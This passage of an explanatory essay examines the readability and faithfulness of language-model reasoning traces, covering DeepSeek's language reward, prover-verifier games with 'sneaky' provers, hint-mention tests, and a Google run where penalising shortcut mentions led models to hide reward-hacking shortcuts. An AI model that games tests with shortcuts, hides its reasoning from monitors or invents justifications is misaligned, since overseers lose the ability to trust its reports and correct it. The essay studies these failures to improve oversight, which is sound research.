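| "5 rounds of 3 minutes is 15 minutes. 15 times 25 is 375." | By guessing, then writing the steps | Yes | Yes | No |

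The last trace is identical to answer B, so no labeller could tell from the text that the model had guessed. A careful reader can judge whether a trace is readable and correct, but testing whether it is faithful requires an experiment on the model.

### What legibility costs

DeepSeek rewarded legibility in R1's traces in a very simple way, by the share of words in the target language:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words}}.$$

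Four of the seven words in the mixed trace, not counting numbers, are English, so it would score 0.57. The other two traces would score 1. DeepSeek added this score to the rest of the reward, so a wrong answer with reasoning entirely in English could get the same total reward as a right answer with reasoning entirely in Chinese.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports a test of this reward on a 7-billion-parameter model. Without it, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. With it, the language stayed consistent, accuracy in mathematics was about the same, and accuracy in programming fell slightly. The loss was small, but the reward also required little. It doesn't depend on whether the words make sense, so C's false line would not lower it.

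In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) set a harder standard, under which a solution is legible if a reader would spot any mistake in it. Working at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family, they first trained a model on school mathematics, rewarding only correct results. Its solutions grew longer because it solved each question in several ways, and they eventually became largely unintelligible, even when the result was right.

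OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports a test of the effect on readers, in which 75 people had 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was correct and made 15,983 judgements in total. People took longer to judge the trained model's solutions than the starting model's, and made nearly twice as many errors. Their performance declined most on questions that the model could not reliably solve, where a person's check would be most useful.

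Their remedy was to train the large model (the prover) against a much smaller one (the verifier), which had about a thousandth of its pretraining computation. Each round had two phases:

1. The verifier learned to predict which solutions had the right result.
2. The prover learned to convince the verifier. For each question, a prompt told it to be either helpful, and convince the verifier of a right result, or sneaky, and convince it of a wrong one.

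The prover's new solutions then went into the verifier's training data, so a trick that worked in one round was less likely to work in the next.

In the version that worked best, the reward depended on how far a solution's verifier score lay above the average for that question. Any solution at or below the average got −1. A helpful solution above the average earned the difference if its result was right and lost it if its result was wrong, and for sneaky solutions this was reversed. With invented verifier scores, the four answers to Joe's question would earn:

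| Answer | Verifier's score | Difference from average | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | −0.6 | −1 | −1 |
| B | 1.4 | +0.6 | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| C | 0.6 | −0.2 | −1 | −1 |
| D | 1.0 | +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.2 |

A helpful prover is penalized more for the bare "375" than for D, which is wrong but fairly convincing. Kirchner and colleagues chose this ordering because training worked less well when correctness came first. C does badly here only because the invented verifier gives it a low score for its false line. If the verifier missed that line, C could get a positive reward, since the program checks only the result.

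By the end of training, people could judge the helpful solutions as well as the starting model's, but accuracy had risen only about half as much as it did with a reward for results alone. Kirchner and colleagues call the lost accuracy a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy at about 60% with this training and about 80% with a reward for results alone.

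Text written to be checkable by a small model was also easier for people to check, which is encouraging. But the study used one easy set of problems, and the results depended heavily on the verifier's size. With a verifier ten times smaller, training became unstable, and with one as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. The loss of accuracy from training for legibility may also be overstated, because the researchers could have stopped the training on results earlier, when solutions were less accurate but more legible.

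They suspected that part of the tax came from making one text do two jobs, since the model had to solve the problem and convince a reader with the same words. Kim and Lee separated the jobs. They trained one Llama 2 model to solve problems and another, the translator, to rewrite its solutions in a checkable form:

| Model | Accuracy on school mathematics |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained on results | 57.0% |
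| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| One model for both jobs | 22.3% |

The tax almost disappears, though Kim and Lee didn't test the rewritten solutions on people. They also call their translator "faithful", but mean only that it keeps the solver's final answer. If the solver had guessed 375, a perfect translator would write answer B, the third trace in the first table. A translator can make a solution easier to check without giving the reader any information about how the model found it.

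### Measuring faithfulness

Early tests of faithfulness involved editing a model's reasoning and checking the effect on its final answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in 2023 by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes or paraphrasing it. For example, a researcher could change "15 minutes" to "12 minutes" in the trace for Joe's question. A model that relies on its steps should then answer 300, while one that had already settled on 375 would probably still give that. Lanham and colleagues found that the influence of the reasoning varied substantially from task to task, so a single faithfulness score for a model can be misleading.

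In most recent measurements of faithfulness, researchers add a hint to the question, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is 365. They ask each question with and without the hint, keep the cases in which the hint changed the answer, and count how often the reasoning trace mentions the hint. When Anthropic's researchers did this in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Traces that omitted the hint were longer on average, so a long trace isn't necessarily complete.

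Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash mentioned the hints least often, 39.7% of the time, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale most often, 89.9% of the time. The rate depended more on a model's family and training than on its size. Models mentioned hints about the user's beliefs only 53.9% of the time.

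A keyword search in the same study found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of the answers that followed. Young takes this as a sign that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation is that answers are much shorter than traces and leave most things out. Either way, a labeller who reads only the answer will usually not learn that a hint influenced it.

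The exact percentages are uncertain. Young had three automatic classifiers label the same 10,276 cases, and their overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. On hints about the user's opinion, two of the classifiers agreed barely more often than they would by chance.

A more basic problem is that a trace can be faithful without naming the hint. A model might recheck its multiplication because the professor's number differs from its own, and write down only the recheck. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a paper by Zaman and Srivastava in which, for some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful under other measures. Low rates of mention therefore show that traces are incomplete, not that they are false.

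Other evidence suggests that models sometimes settle on an answer early. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin trained simple classifiers, called probes, on a model's internal activity from before it wrote any reasoning. The probes were as good at predicting whether the model would use a hint as a language model that read the whole reasoning trace. This is consistent with the model guessing first and writing the derivation afterwards, but it doesn't prove it, because a model can be predictably inclined towards an answer and still need the steps to reach it.

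Reinforcement learning on results doesn't reliably fix this. Young says it modestly improved faithfulness in the Anthropic study, then stopped helping. When the researchers rewarded wrong answers that followed the hints, the models learned to use the hints but mentioned them less than 2% of the time. Exame reports that the models often made up justifications for the wrong answers. Nobody had rated their reasoning, so rewarding answers alone can be enough to produce unfaithful reasoning.

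### Google's accidental penalty

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way to earn the reward without doing the task as intended, such as writing code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected outputs.

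Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes these figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which gives the details. The run was small and not part of any released model.

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words associated with shortcuts in the trace | Down 61% |
| Features associated with shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the trace didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

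If the 26% rise means 26% more shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there would be 126 at the end. The unmentioned ones would have risen from 11 to about 46, while the mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to about 80. Someone who counted only the words would have wrongly concluded that shortcuts were disappearing. The model seems to have written less about shortcuts even when it did mention them.

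In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. The comparison isn't evidence that the penalty also caused the extra shortcuts, because the quoted passage doesn't include the number of shortcuts in the comparison run, and reinforcement learning often increases them anyway.

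The formula for the best policy shows why a penalty on text can work like this. Suppose a model solves 80% of tasks as intended, takes a shortcut and mentions it in 18%, and takes one silently in 2%. Shortcuts earn 0.3 points more on average because they pass the tests more often, and $\beta$ is 0.1. A penalty then applies whenever the trace mentions a shortcut:

| Penalty | As intended | Shortcut, mentioned | Shortcut, silent |
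|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 18% | 2% |
| None | 17% | 75% | 8% |
| 0.2 points | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| 0.5 points | 65% | 2% | 33% |

The penalty reduces the total number of shortcuts, because some of them no longer earn more reward than honest work. But a silent shortcut keeps its full advantage of 0.3 points, so training still increases its frequency relative to honest work as strongly as before. Even an enormous penalty would leave silent shortcuts in about a third of the tasks. To remove them, the developer would have to fix the tests that reward them.

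### The case against rating the trace

Many researchers conclude that people shouldn't rate the reasoning at all, because they think an unrated trace contains useful information that the answer leaves out. Korbak and colleagues reason that the trace may show things a model has learned to keep out of its answers, since training doesn't directly reward the trace for making a good impression. Measurements of faithfulness support a modest version of this claim, because an incomplete record is still more useful than having none.

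Seeing a model's reasoning doesn't always make violations easier to catch, though. Exame reports a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which one OpenAI model checked another's actions for violations. It missed 19% of them when it had only the record of actions, and 51% when it also had the full reasoning. A plausible trace can evidently lead a reader to dismiss a justified suspicion, but this test covered only one pair of related models, and in other studies the reasoning helped.

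The argument also assumes that labellers can respond only to what the trace contains, which is hard to dispute. A labeller who reads "I'll just return the expected output" will mark the trace down, but can't do so for a plan the trace omits. Labellers could therefore reward traces that leave such plans out, even if every labeller wanted honesty.

Omission can spread only if the model can drop the words and keep the behaviour, as happened in Google's run. This should be harder when a model needs to write out a plan to carry it out, because removing the text would also remove the behaviour. Joe's question is easy enough for many models to answer without writing any steps, but a long proof isn't. So the danger from rating a trace probably depends on the task, and may grow as models learn to do more without writing it down.

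In the table above, a penalty of 0.5 points cuts shortcuts from 83% of tasks to 35%, so a developer who cared only about reducing shortcuts would use it. However, the reasoning traces don't mention nearly all the shortcuts that remain. Without the penalty, the model would take far more shortcuts, but the developer could read about most of them in the traces, then find and repair the faulty tests. Leaving out the penalty helps only if the developer reads the traces and acts on them.

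### Three replies

One reply is that unrated reasoning doesn't stay readable. In Kirchner and colleagues' study, solutions became unintelligible when only results were rewarded, and DeepSeek's model increasingly mixed languages. Nobody can check a trace they can't read, even if it is faithful. In *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research partly answers this by arguing that messy, jargon-filled reasoning is a better sign than it looks. He cites research in which models wrote more reasoning that rationalised their behaviour when their incentives had moved away from their stated values. On this view, developers should worry more about a trace that reads like a polished defence.

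A developer can also leave the reasoning trace as it is and have a second model write a readable version, as Kim and Lee did. Kirchner and colleagues themselves suggest this, warning that optimising the reasoning text could limit accuracy and make a model more likely to hide its intentions.

But some rewards for readability are riskier than others. DeepSeek's language reward gives a model no reason to leave out a thought, because admitting a shortcut in English scores as well as any other English text. Google's penalty fell on exactly the words that revealed the shortcut. The risk from human ratings of clarity would lie somewhere in between, because labellers who dislike shortcuts, hesitation or false starts may score them as unclear. The AI judge in Zhao and colleagues' experiment preferred solutions without backtracking.

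Another reply is that rating answers also shapes the trace, so a model that learns to keep doubts out of its answers may also write fewer of them in its reasoning. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists this indirect pressure as a possible reason traces are becoming harder to monitor. If so, a ban on rating traces removes only the most direct pressure on them.

It is unclear how strong this spillover is. An OpenAI study offers indirect evidence by testing how well models follow instructions about wording, such as a ban on a certain word. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that most of the models tested obeyed less than 10% of the time in their reasoning but between 38% and 69% of the time in their answers. Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards made them much worse at following these instructions in their reasoning. So models don't write both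 parts in the same way. But a reward could still affect a model's reasoning even if the model fails to follow instructions there, since Google's penalty changed the wording of a trace without any instruction to do so.

The last reply is that feedback on reasoning may be safer if it comes early, before there is a reward to protect. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues, in *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, fine-tuned a model to say so when a hint in the prompt influenced its answer. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on questions where following new kinds of hint earned a reward for wrong answers:

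| Training before reinforcement learning | Answers that exploited a hint without mentioning it | Rate of mentioning the hint's influence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 10% |
| Fine-tuning to resist hints | 99% | 1% |
| Fine-tuning to mention hints | 6% | 94% |

All these figures were measured after reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning alone had raised the rate of mentioning hints from 8% to 42%, and reinforcement learning then more than doubled it, although the reward did not depend on mentioning the hint. Perhaps traces that mentioned the hint led more reliably to the rewarded answer, so training made those traces more likely too.

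The model did not behave any better. Siegel and Turpin's *Beyond the Black Box* reports that all the models learned to exploit the hints and only this one disclosed it. This is the reverse of Google's result, because the text became more honest while the behaviour stayed bad. The more honest text is a large improvement for a developer who wants to find faulty rewards.

Legibility may also depend on the order of training. In gdmalignment's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Google DeepMind's alignment team gives it as an example of a property that may be path dependent, meaning that early training affects the final result. DeepSeek used R1's first demonstrations to try to set a readable style in advance, but still needed its language reward afterwards. Early examples may therefore be enough to make a habit last if reinforcement learning happens to favour it, such as naming a useful hint,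 but not if reinforcement learning gradually weakens it.

Light feedback during reinforcement learning is generally harder to defend, because with a KL penalty as weak as DeepSeek's, even a tiny bonus for tidy traces could have a large effect over a long run. A developer trying this could train a second copy without the bonus and compare how often each model's traces mention the shortcuts and hints it used.
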